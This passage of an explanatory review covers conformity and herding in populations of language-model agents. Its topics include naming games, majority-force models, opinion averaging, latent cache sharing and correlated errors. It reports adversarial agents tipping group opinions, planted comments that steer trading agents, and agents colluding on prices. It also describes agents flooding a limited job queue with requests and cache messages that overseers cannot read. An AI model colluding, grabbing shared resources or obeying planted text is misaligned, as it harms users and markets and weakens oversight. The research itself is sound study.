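The simple mathematical naming game, with a fixed preference added, only amplifies that preference. Which convention a population settles on also depends on the language model. All four models had nearly the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

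As groups grew, the same word won more often. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9 per cent of runs with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically all of them with 1,000. A single lucky match can decide the outcome among three agents, but among 1,000 the lucky matches on the two words nearly cancel out, leaving a small bias in how agents react to what they remember, which adds up over many meetings.

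Flint and colleagues describe a very large group with this equation:

dx(k)/dt = −x(k) + Σ x(i) × x(j) × P(k; i, j)

Here x(k) is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and P(k; i, j) is the chance that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The sum runs over all pairs of memories. The first term counts agents that leave state k, and the second counts those that arrive. The equation is deterministic and all agents start with empty memories, so a very large group has only one possible outcome, even in cases where agreement on either word would be stable once reached.

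The population size at which the outcome becomes certain varies widely. It was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". For a few word pairs, large Llama populations often failed to agree. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so the group stayed mixed.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that a word that wins every time is not a norm, because a norm could have turned out differently. Whether it counts as a norm depends on the definition, since the losing word would have served the agents equally well. A word that wins every time can also look like one the agents all preferred from the start. Testing the agents separately rules this out in cases where interaction reverses their preference, because on their own they favour the other word.

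Flint and colleagues also had agents give short reasons for their picks, and larger groups again showed a stronger bias. In all their runs any agent could meet any other, but *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses their stored probabilities for agents that can meet only some of the others.

### The majority force

The study that Öz reported on, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, Science Advances, 2026), lets agents see the whole group, which they never do in the naming game. An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the method in detail.

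Half the agents start with one meaningless letter as their "opinion" and half with another. At each step, a computer picks one agent at random and shows it a list of all the others, described as its friends, with the opinion each supports. The agent replies with the opinion it will support. It has no memory, isn't shown its own current opinion, and gets no reward. The researchers randomly swapped the two letters during a run to cancel out any preference for one of them.

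The state of the group is a single number m, the lead of the first option. It equals the number of agents who support the first option minus the number who support the second, divided by the size of the group. If 60 of 100 agents support the first option, m is 0.2, and if only 40 do, m is −0.2. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picks the first option closely follows this rule:

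P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin. β is the majority force, which measures how strongly an agent's choice follows the current majority. An agent picks either option with equal probability if β is 0, and always joins the majority if β is very large. With a lead of 0.2, an agent joins the majority 55 per cent of the time if β is 0.5 and 65 per cent of the time if β is 1.5.

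If all the agents chose again after seeing a lead of m, the new lead would be tanh(βm) on average. When βm is small, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so each round multiplies a small lead by about β, which is why the threshold is 1. With β = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 shrinks to 0.10 and then 0.05, and a large group stays split roughly in half. With β = 1.5, the same lead grows to 0.29, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.68. Growth slows because the curve flattens, and the lead settles near 0.86, where tanh(1.5 × 0.86) is also about 0.86. The agents actually update one at a time, which changes the pace but not where the lead settles. If the group starts exactly tied, chance produces the first small lead.

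With a lead of 0.86, about seven in every hundred agents are still on the other side. To become unanimous in a reasonable time, a group needs a β of about half the natural logarithm of its size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. The time to full agreement grows slowly with group size above that level but exponentially below it, because unanimity then depends on a rare chance fluctuation.

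Physicists use the same rule in a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the way most others do. The resemblance is only mathematical, but it let De Marzo and colleagues use existing results about the magnet model instead of deriving them.

### Which groups can agree

In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one of the ten models that the rule didn't fit, because it sometimes went against a small majority.

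For most models, β fell as the group grew, so these models had a critical size beyond which they could no longer reliably reach full agreement. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The critical size grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose, since people in groups don't settle questions by reading a list of everybody's current opinion.

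De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the decline in β comes from the social setting and not from poor counting. To test whether agents fail to agree because they lose track of the majority in a long list, they gave the models lists of letters and asked which letter was the most frequent. Models with a weak majority force did well. On lists of 501 letters that were close to evenly split, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75 per cent.

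In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) tested six models, some of them newer, and reached the opposite conclusion. All six followed a strong majority at every group size, but GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B became worse at following a narrow one as the group grew. When Itkin added the totals for each option to the prompt, GPT-4o's decline disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 showed no decline even without the totals.

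The two conclusions differ less than they seem to. Itkin also asked GPT-4o which opinion was more common, and its answers did not get worse with longer lists. So the model can find the majority when asked to, but doesn't reliably do so when asked to choose an opinion to support. Adding the totals means the model doesn't have to find the majority itself. A designer could therefore get agents to agree just by showing them a count, which is another reason to leave counts out if herding is a concern.

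Itkin treats a group as able to agree at any size if β stays above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority but not for unanimity. DeepSeek's β, for example, stayed at about 1.9. By the rule above, about 97 per cent of a group of 1,000 DeepSeek agents would settle on one side, and the group would almost never become unanimous.

### Opinions that agents already lean towards

Most choices have more content than a choice between two letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran the same procedure with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as pro-immigration and anti-immigration, or cats and dogs. They tested nine models, mostly in groups of 50, and added a second number to the rule:

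P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The bias h measures how far the agents lean towards one option regardless of what the others choose. An agent with an h of 0.1 treats an even split as if its favoured option were ahead by 0.1, or 55 to 45.

When β is above 1 and the bias is small enough, the group has two stable states, one favouring each option. Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards the first. When 90 per cent of them started with the second, almost every run stayed there. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model's bias was so strong that the group settled on renewable energy however it started.

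The largest bias that still allows a group to get stuck on its less favoured side is:

h(max) = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The function artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β = 1.5 the limit is about 0.14, and with β = 3 it is about 0.43, so a stronger majority force lets a group get stuck on opinions that its members like less. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. In simulations that started with 95 per cent of the agents on the less favoured side, the formula correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from those where it recovered.

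De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues also added stubborn agents to a group and later removed them. With 35 stubborn agents among 50 ordinary ones, the group switched to "biological sex classification" and kept that opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. The ordinary agents had no memory of the stubborn ones, but each read a list on which most of the others now held the new opinion. On the topic of energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

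Thirty-five adversarial agents against 50 is hardly a small number, although the abstract describes "small numbers of adversarial agents". The number needed depends on β and h, and according to the paper, fewer than 10 per cent were enough in some cases. An attacker might also need fewer agents than the formula predicts, because the effect depends on the share of opinions that the others see, and a few agents that post constantly can account for a large share.

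In this study, β stayed level or rose slightly, rather than falling, as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents in the three models tested for this, while the bias shrank. These models were newer than most of those in the earlier experiment and, if Itkin is right, may simply be better at reading long lists. Larger models tended to have a higher β than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

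In the Asch-style tests, by contrast, larger models often yielded less, but those questions had right answers, which larger models are more likely to be sure of. Here the prompt gives an agent only two labels and a list of what others support, with no evidence or reasons for either label, so following the list is a reasonable way to answer.

### What "misalignment" means here

Both papers with "misalignment" in their titles depart from the word's usual meaning in AI safety, where a misaligned model acts against human values or its developers' intentions. Flint and colleagues use it for a gap between what agents prefer individually and what their group settles on, which they state is distinct from a conflict with human values. A group that talked its members out of a prejudice would therefore count as misaligned. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues call a group misaligned when it ends up on the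 opposite side from the one it would reach from an even start.

The experiment by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues doesn't show that a tipped population would "systematically deviate from human values", as their discussion warns. Some of the pairs of options are trivial, such as pizza and pasta, and most are political disputes in which a model's usual lean is not a safety feature. PsyPost describes the groups as taking positions that may oppose their built-in safety training, but the agents only declared opinions. Nobody asked them to do anything harmful, so the experiment can't show whether a majority would persuade them to. The agents had a strong lean on energy, and conformity did not permanently overturn it.

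The results apply best to choices where agreement matters more than what the agents agree on, such as file names, formats or the order of routine steps. In these cases, an early accident or a hidden bias can determine which convention all the agents adopt. An operator might never notice a poor convention, because each agent would seem sensible when tested alone.

These findings apply less well to decisions with evidence on each side. An agent that remembers its position and the reasons for it should be harder to sway than one that sees only a list. De Marzo told PsyPost that goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier, but this assumes the agents gain by agreeing. Agents with competing goals or different information could stay divided even with a strong majority force.

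Even in these simple experiments, details of the prompt affect the results. One of Bin Tareaf's models stopped forming conventions when he laid out the agents' personas as a table instead of a sentence. When De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues reworded the introduction to their prompt in five ways, the curve stayed S-shaped, but β and h shifted enough that a group could get stuck on a given opinion under one wording and not under another. To know whether a group is at risk, an operator would have to measure both numbers with the prompts its agents actually receive.

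## What faster and richer communication changes

AI agents can exchange messages every few seconds, write to hundreds of peers at once and pass on whole documents. It is tempting to conclude that they must conform faster than people because they have more bandwidth, meaning that more information passes between them in a given time. But bandwidth combines several quantities that do different things:

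- how often agents exchange messages
- how many peers each agent hears from
- how much each message carries
- whether the receiver can check what it receives

How often agents exchange messages and how many peers they have mostly affect how quickly they agree. Whether they agree on something true depends more on what the messages contain and whether agents can check them.

### Agreement by averaging

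In 1974 the American statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how contact produces agreement. Each agent's opinion is a number, such as its estimate of the chance that a claim is true. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours':

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of all opinions in round t, and W is a table of weights. Each row of W holds the weights one agent gives to every agent, including itself. The weights in each row add up to 1.

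The speed of agreement depends on the eigenvalues of W, which are the factors by which W multiplies patterns of opinion that otherwise keep their shape. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to the pattern in which everyone agrees. The second-largest in absolute value, λ, corresponds to the disagreement that fades most slowly. After t rounds, about λ^t of that disagreement remains.

When ten agents all hear one another and weigh everyone equally, each adopts the group's average in the first round, so they agree immediately and λ is 0. In a ring of ten, where each agent gives a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours, disagreement between opposite sides of the ring fades slowest, and λ is (1 + 2 cos 36°)/3, or about 0.873. The table adds two intermediate cases, in which agents also hear from the next nearest, with equal weight on everyone they hear.

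| Neighbours each agent hears | λ | Rounds until disagreement falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.873 | 34 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 11 |
| 6 | 0.374 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |

Sending messages more often shortens each round but changes nothing in this table. If the agents in the ring exchanged opinions every ten seconds, they would agree in under six minutes, while ten people who did so once a week would need about eight months. The agents would look far more conformist if judged by elapsed time, even though each exchange shifted their opinions exactly as much as it shifted the people's.

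Agreeing faster does not make a group less accurate here, because all four groups end up at the average of their initial opinions, whether they take one round or 34. If others give some agents more weight, the outcome leans towards those agents' initial opinions, but that also depends on who listens to whom, not on speed.

DeGroot's model predicts how quickly disagreement shrinks in groups of language models much better than it predicts where their opinions end up. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. A second model scored each message from "against" to "for". Disagreement shrank exponentially, and the time it took to halve closely matched the theoretical value, ln 2/(−ln λ), which is about five rounds for the ring above.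 But DeGroot's model correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, neutral or against only 32 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to drift against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, whatever their initial opinions.

The prompts told the agents how much weight to give their own previous opinion, so the match on speed mainly shows that they could follow an instruction to average. When the prompts gave no weights, about twice as much disagreement remained at the end.

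Models may not average their peers' opinions at all. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) told agents only what percentage of their peers disagreed with them. Agents hardly moved while the percentage was low, then switched abruptly. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched when a minority did. An agent with a threshold like Gemini's could hear from the same divided group every second and mostly keep its opinion, whereas DeGroot's agents move a little each time. Researchers have extended the averaging model with terms for stubbornness, built-in bias and a preference for like-minded peers, as in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026). How well such versions fit varies by language model. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*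 (2026), DeepSeek V3 fitted best and Mistral Large worst.

### When slower groups are more often right

DeGroot's agents receive no new evidence after the start. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied simulated scientists who keep experimenting, and found that faster communication can do harm in that case. His scientists choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each tries whichever treatment currently seems better, sees their neighbours' results as well as their own, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Scientists connected in a ring took longer to settle on a treatment than scientists who all saw one another's results, but they settled on the better one more reliably.

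In a fully connected group, a run of unlucky results can mislead everyone at once. Suppose ten undecided scientists each try a new treatment on ten patients. It works 51 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the old one, and a scientist drops it if fewer than half of the patients they know of recovered. If everyone sees all 100 results, there is a 38 per cent chance that all ten drop the better treatment, and then nobody produces the results that would show their mistake.

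In a ring, each scientist sees 30 results. All ten drop the new treatment only if, for every three neighbouring scientists, fewer than 15 of their 30 patients recovered. This can happen only if 46 or fewer of the 100 patients recovered, which has a probability of about 18 per cent, and even then it is unlikely. Usually at least one scientist continues with the new treatment for a while, and the others may return to it after seeing the results.

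Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor objected in 2017 that this advantage exists only in a narrow range of cases, where there are few scientists, each collects little data, and the two treatments are almost equally good. The example supports their objection, because if the new treatment worked 60 per cent of the time, the chance of a fully connected group dropping it after the first round would fall from 38 per cent to under 2 per cent. Outside that narrow range, connecting everyone mainly makes learning faster. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran simulations of this kind on records of real contacts between people. Some of its networks never agreed on the wrong answer, which the paper likewise attributes to their size.

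Zollman's result therefore matters for agents that work on hard problems and decide for themselves what to try next, such as a team testing several designs for a program. It hardly applies to agents that only vote on a question, because their votes don't affect what evidence anyone collects.

### Network shape in groups of language models

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, asked groups of seven agents to judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. The agents exchanged verdicts for up to ten rounds, and each heard from two to six others. In most runs, a formula combined the agents' verdicts, weighted by their stated confidence, so their results partly reflect the formula. The table covers the runs in which the agents received only their neighbours' messages.

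| Model | Accuracy, 2 neighbours | Accuracy, 6 neighbours | Rounds to agree, 2 neighbours | Rounds to agree, 6 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 74% | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 76% | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 75% | 6.7 | 5.1 |

Hearing from everyone saved about two rounds, a much smaller gain than in the averaging example, and accuracy rose slightly. This doesn't contradict Zollman, since the agents collected no new evidence. Han and colleagues also found that GPT-4o groups made more high-confidence errors when each agent had more neighbours and gave its own view less weight. A densely connected group can therefore be right more often but harder to correct when it is wrong.

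The explanation that giving neighbours more weight can speed up agreement doesn't fit the study's own figures. Fully connected GPT-4o groups took 5.8 rounds to agree when the formula ignored an agent's own verdict and 2.9 when it ignored the neighbours' verdicts. Even in the second, supposedly independent setting, the prompt showed each agent its neighbours' views, so the models could conform before the formula was applied.

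Much larger simulations suggest that agents with only a few contacts each can reach agreement with most of the speed of agents that can meet anyone. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* placed up to 100,000 simulated agents on networks to play the naming game, using stored probabilities from four models. With QwQ-32B's probabilities and four neighbours each, 10,000 agents took up to twelve times as long to settle on a word as agents that could meet anyone. With 16 neighbours, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. Results were similar for two of the other models, but Llama's depended on the pair of words.

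The network's shape seldom affected which word won, but it strongly affected how easily an outsider could overturn the winner. In a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, committed agents had to make up 16 per cent of the population to overturn it when placed at random, but only 3 per cent when they held the best-connected positions. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching a few well-connected agents than from sending messages faster.

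Other experiments disagree about whether sparse groups reach agreement at all. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026), only fully connected groups consistently solved a task that required everyone to agree, and they did it in three rounds whatever their size. Sparse groups broke into clusters that couldn't merge. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which each agent agrees with its neighbours but the group stays divided. On contested questions with no right answer, *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) found that the network changed how often each final state occurred but did not determine which one a group reached. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title.

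More links usually mean more messages, and most experiments don't separate the two, but *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) does. In its test, agents who received an error adopted it about a third of the time in every network. The error spread further in denser networks because more agents received it. In the paper's mathematical model, extra links no longer make it easier for an error to take hold if each sender has a fixed number of messages to divide among its neighbours.

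### People and agents on the same channel

The ideal test of whether bandwidth explains conformity would vary it for both people and agents. Nobody appears to have done this, but *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) comes close by holding bandwidth roughly constant. The study repeated, with LLM agents, an experiment that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had run with people. Sixteen players search a hidden landscape for the highest point over 15 rounds. In each round, they pick a square on a grid, learn its value, and see the squares and values that three neighbours have found.

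The agents, which ran on gpt-oss-120b, picked a square close to one of their neighbours' previous picks 77 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people. By the last round the agents were only 2 or 3 squares apart on average, while people were still about 10 apart. The agents had no more neighbours, rounds or information than people, so bandwidth can't explain why they converged more.

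Copying could help, because everybody gains by moving to the highest point found so far. Two conventional search programs copied almost as often as the agents but scored higher because of whom they copied. The correlation between how much players copied and how well they scored was at least 0.87 for those programs, 0.69 for people and only 0.25 for the agents. The agents seem to have moved towards their neighbours without much regard for what the neighbours had found.

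Groups of people and groups of search programs did somewhat better when the paths between players were shorter. The agents showed this pattern only after He and colleagues told them to pick their first square at random. Without that instruction, they chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. Adding the one-sentence instruction raised their average score by 9.4 points, more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks. Networks with longer paths had no advantage even on the most rugged landscapes. All the agents ran on one model with one prompt, so the results may not hold for other models or prompts.

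### Passing on internal numbers

The agents discussed so far exchange text or numbers that people can read. In latent communication, agents exchange their models' internal numerical states instead of written text, which greatly increases how much information one message can carry.

When a model reads text, each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. To process the next token, a layer compares it with all the earlier keys and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and this cache is in effect its working memory of the text.

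LatentMAS, a system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, passes this memory from one agent to the next:

1. The sender reads the question and its instructions.
2. It reasons without choosing words, by feeding its last layer's output back in as its next input, up to 80 times.
3. It hands its whole cache to the receiver.
4. The receiver puts that cache in front of its own and continues as though it had read and thought all of it itself.

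Only the last agent in the chain writes text. Zou and colleagues report that the chain is up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than single agents or agents that exchange text, and answers about four times as fast. Copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, but different models generally need a translation step, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) built a small translator and found that it was 8.5 times as fast as text and gave 23 per cent more answers that were exactly correct.

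These gains don't show that the receiver uses what the sender worked out. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver a cache that the sender had made for a different question. On standard tests of mathematics and science, this swap changed the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by less than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. On a medical test, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, and swapping it lowered accuracy by only 0.4. Most of the benefit there came from having some well-formed cache, not from its content.

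The content did matter when the receiver needed it. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender made-up facts that the receiver couldn't know or guess. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly when the cache contained the facts, and about a quarter of them, the rate expected from guessing, when it didn't. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found that only part of the gain on a set of hard mathematics problems depended on the message's content. Latent messages raised a small model's score by 15 points, and about 8 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem. More latent reasoning isn't always better, since in *LatentLens* (2026) the same small model gradually got worse as the number of latent steps grew.

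No published experiment seems to have measured whether latent messages make agents conform more than text does. The closest result also comes from Cheng and colleagues. When they swapped caches in the test with made-up facts, about 64 per cent of the receiver's answers matched the wrong cache, compared with 21 to 23 per cent when the cache held nothing relevant. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), replacing a fact in the hidden message likewise moved the receiver towards the replacement answer. But these receivers had no answer of their own to give up, because the message was their only source. A test of conformity would start with questions the receiver gets right alone, then deliver the same wrong answers from peers either as text or as a cache.

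A cache may have a larger effect. Text can identify agent 3 as the source of a claim, which lets the receiver discount it. In LatentMAS the receiver continues from the sender's memory as if it were its own, so it may have less reason to treat the content as another agent's opinion. People also can't read a cache, which rules out the simplest way of finding where a group went wrong. But a cache includes the material the sender read, and the receiver could use it to notice a mistake that a one-line answer would have hidden.

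### Copies that merge what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital minds have a much greater advantage in communication than these messages provide. People can pass on what they learn only in sentences, which carry perhaps a hundred bits each, and the listener has to work out how to change their own brain to match. Identical copies of a model can instead share the changes to their weights. Thousands of copies can each study different data, and each then has what all the others learned.

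Developers already train large models this way. Each copy works out how its weights should change to fit its own share of the data, and all the copies then apply the average:

new weights = old weights − step size × average of the copies' gradients

A copy's gradient has one number for each weight, and together these numbers give the direction in which changing the weights would increase the copy's errors. Like DeGroot's fully connected group, the copies reach the average of their gradients in one round, but each copy contributes billions of numbers instead of one.

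The copies Hinton describes merge what they learn more than they persuade each other. No copy weighs a claim against its own view, and none can refuse a change. They start and end each round identical, so they have no separate opinions that could conform. Merging also requires access to the weights, which usually stay fixed while agents work, so two instances that meet on a forum can change only each other's context. Hinton's argument explains how a lesson or a mistake could reach every copy of a model at its next training run, but it is not evidence that agents in conversation herd faster than people.

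### Reasons and evidence

Richer messages could also make herding less likely, since the herds in the cascade model depend on agents not seeing one another's test results. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) uses simulations like Zollman's and finds that copying others can help when it is the only way to learn what they know, but generally does harm when agents can see one another's evidence directly.

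The information agents choose to share matters more than how much they write. *Consilience* (2026) gives an example in which three agents choose between two apartments, and each has information the others lack. In an ordinary discussion, they keep repeating the facts they all know and choose the wrong apartment. They choose correctly once they share their private facts.

Reasons are less dependable than facts. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. When the agents disagreed on a question, each reconsidered its answer under three conditions. The table shows how often individual agents were right on the disputed questions, and how often the majority was right on all 4,900.

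| What the agent saw | Agents right, disputed questions | Majority right, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no peers | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Reconsidered alone | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| Saw peers' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| Saw peers' answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Seeing peers' reasoning helped individual agents a little, but it improved the majority vote no more than having the agents think again alone, and it used 57 per cent more tokens. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer when shown only its peers' answers but gave way when shown their reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 of these cases and from right to wrong in 166.

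Hao and colleagues then gave agents a wrong answer from a single peer, using questions on which GPT-4o had been easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64 per cent of the time when it came alone, and 87 per cent when it came with a plausible but false argument. The argument raised the rate from 20 to 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23 to 54 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. The added length may partly explain the increase, but for all three models the false argument also worked better than general text that didn't address the question.

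An agent benefits from a richer message only if it can tell a good argument from a bad one. If its peers send only their answers, it has almost no basis for judging them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that instructing a model to trust its own answer made it reject right and wrong peers alike. Letting the model reason before it answered was the only change that made it better at both resisting wrong peers and learning from right ones, and it did so only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer themselves.

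## Agreement that comes from sharing a model

Agents can also agree without exchanging messages. If instances of one model get the same instructions and tools, they compute almost the same probabilities for what to write next, so their choices differ mostly by chance. Suppose a model starting a software project gives its code branch a particular name 60 per cent of the time. If an operator starts 30 instances on unconnected machines, about 18 will choose that name.

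Agents that agree only because they share a model aren't herding, since none has responded to another's choice. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse", in which similar models share a weakness, separately from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors.

Running the agents independently as a baseline helps separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of contact. If 18 of 30 agents choose the same name when they work alone and 28 do when they can see one another's branches, contact accounts for about ten of the choices. A small difference could be chance, because the baseline number would vary between about 13 and 23 from run to run. The baseline also can't reveal a group bias that arises only through interaction, such as the one in the naming game.

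### What copies of one model did

The branch name example comes from the Anthropic run mentioned at the start, in which 18 of 30 agents chose "mvp-game-loop". They had all started together, so few can have seen the name before choosing it. Anthropic's researchers call individual agents "low variance", meaning that they often do the same thing where people would do many different things.

In a writing workshop with no assigned topic, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs presumably couldn't read one another's work, so the repetition between runs suggests an effect of the shared model and provides a baseline for agreement without communication. In another group, which was asked to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by following rays of light, or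 a compiler that can translate its own source code. These agents could talk to one another, so influence may explain part of the overlap.

Similarity does more damage when agents compete for something scarce. Anthropic's researchers had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. One agent doing this might have caused little trouble, but they all chose the same approach. Cutting contact between the agents would not have helped. The researchers suggest giving them a forum where they can agree on rules. It is unclear how much the shared model mattered, since people also jam a queue when each of them gains by pushing in.

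The pricing game raises a similar doubt. Its sellers matched prices even without a private channel, but competing sellers with equal costs should also arrive at the same price, close to cost. Anthropic's researchers nonetheless describe the result as collusion, and a shared model could make collusion easier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) explains that sellers who can't talk must find a common price and predict how rivals would react to a cut, and both are easier when the rivals decide in the same way. But mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion in that study. Sellers running different models also colluded in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where a larger model set a high price and a smaller one followed it.

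Anthropic's researchers expect more variation among agents in real-world use than in their tests, because those agents will have different backgrounds and therefore different contexts, and presumably won't all be Claude. They still expect many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, though they did not run these tasks with people.

### Different models, similar mistakes

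Models from different companies also have a lot in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set, where random guessing would give 33 per cent. On the other, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

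Random guessing is a weak baseline for shared errors, because test writers include tempting wrong options that people would also pick more often. Comparing different pairs of models is more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies with different architectures. The mistakes that remain as models improve may therefore become more alike.

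Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 requests with no right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They put each request to each model 50 times and measured how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of the Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

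Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these figures lack a proper comparison. The original baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, which any two sensible answers to the same request would exceed. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested.

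Schaeffer and colleagues also gave the request about time to 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared time to a river. People have used that metaphor since antiquity, and nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers to compare. In a small pilot, the researchers suspected that language models had written most of the paid participants' answers. Without human answers, the results can't show that models' answers are more alike than people's, but they do show that an operator who asks a second model for a fresh idea will often get the first model's idea again.

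More recent models still get some of the same questions wrong, even when those questions have right answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A few of those failures may come from errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would mark every model wrong. Among 15 of the models, errors correlated only slightly more within a provider's model family than between families (0.53 against 0.46 on one mix of questions, and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder test).

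Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the same trend in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. What remained was more strongly correlated among more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. This evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be, because all 21 pairs in the analysis come from the same seven models.

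Ross and colleagues also simulated whole markets. Agents that read accurate information brought the price closer to the true value, and the more of them there were, the closer it came. But when every agent read the same comments saying that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the price ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so some of the error came from agents following instructions. Either way, the agents made the same error because they had all read the same text.

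### How many opinions a group is worth

Statisticians have a formula for how much information remains when opinions overlap. Suppose every agent's error has variance σ², and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average error of n agents then has this variance:

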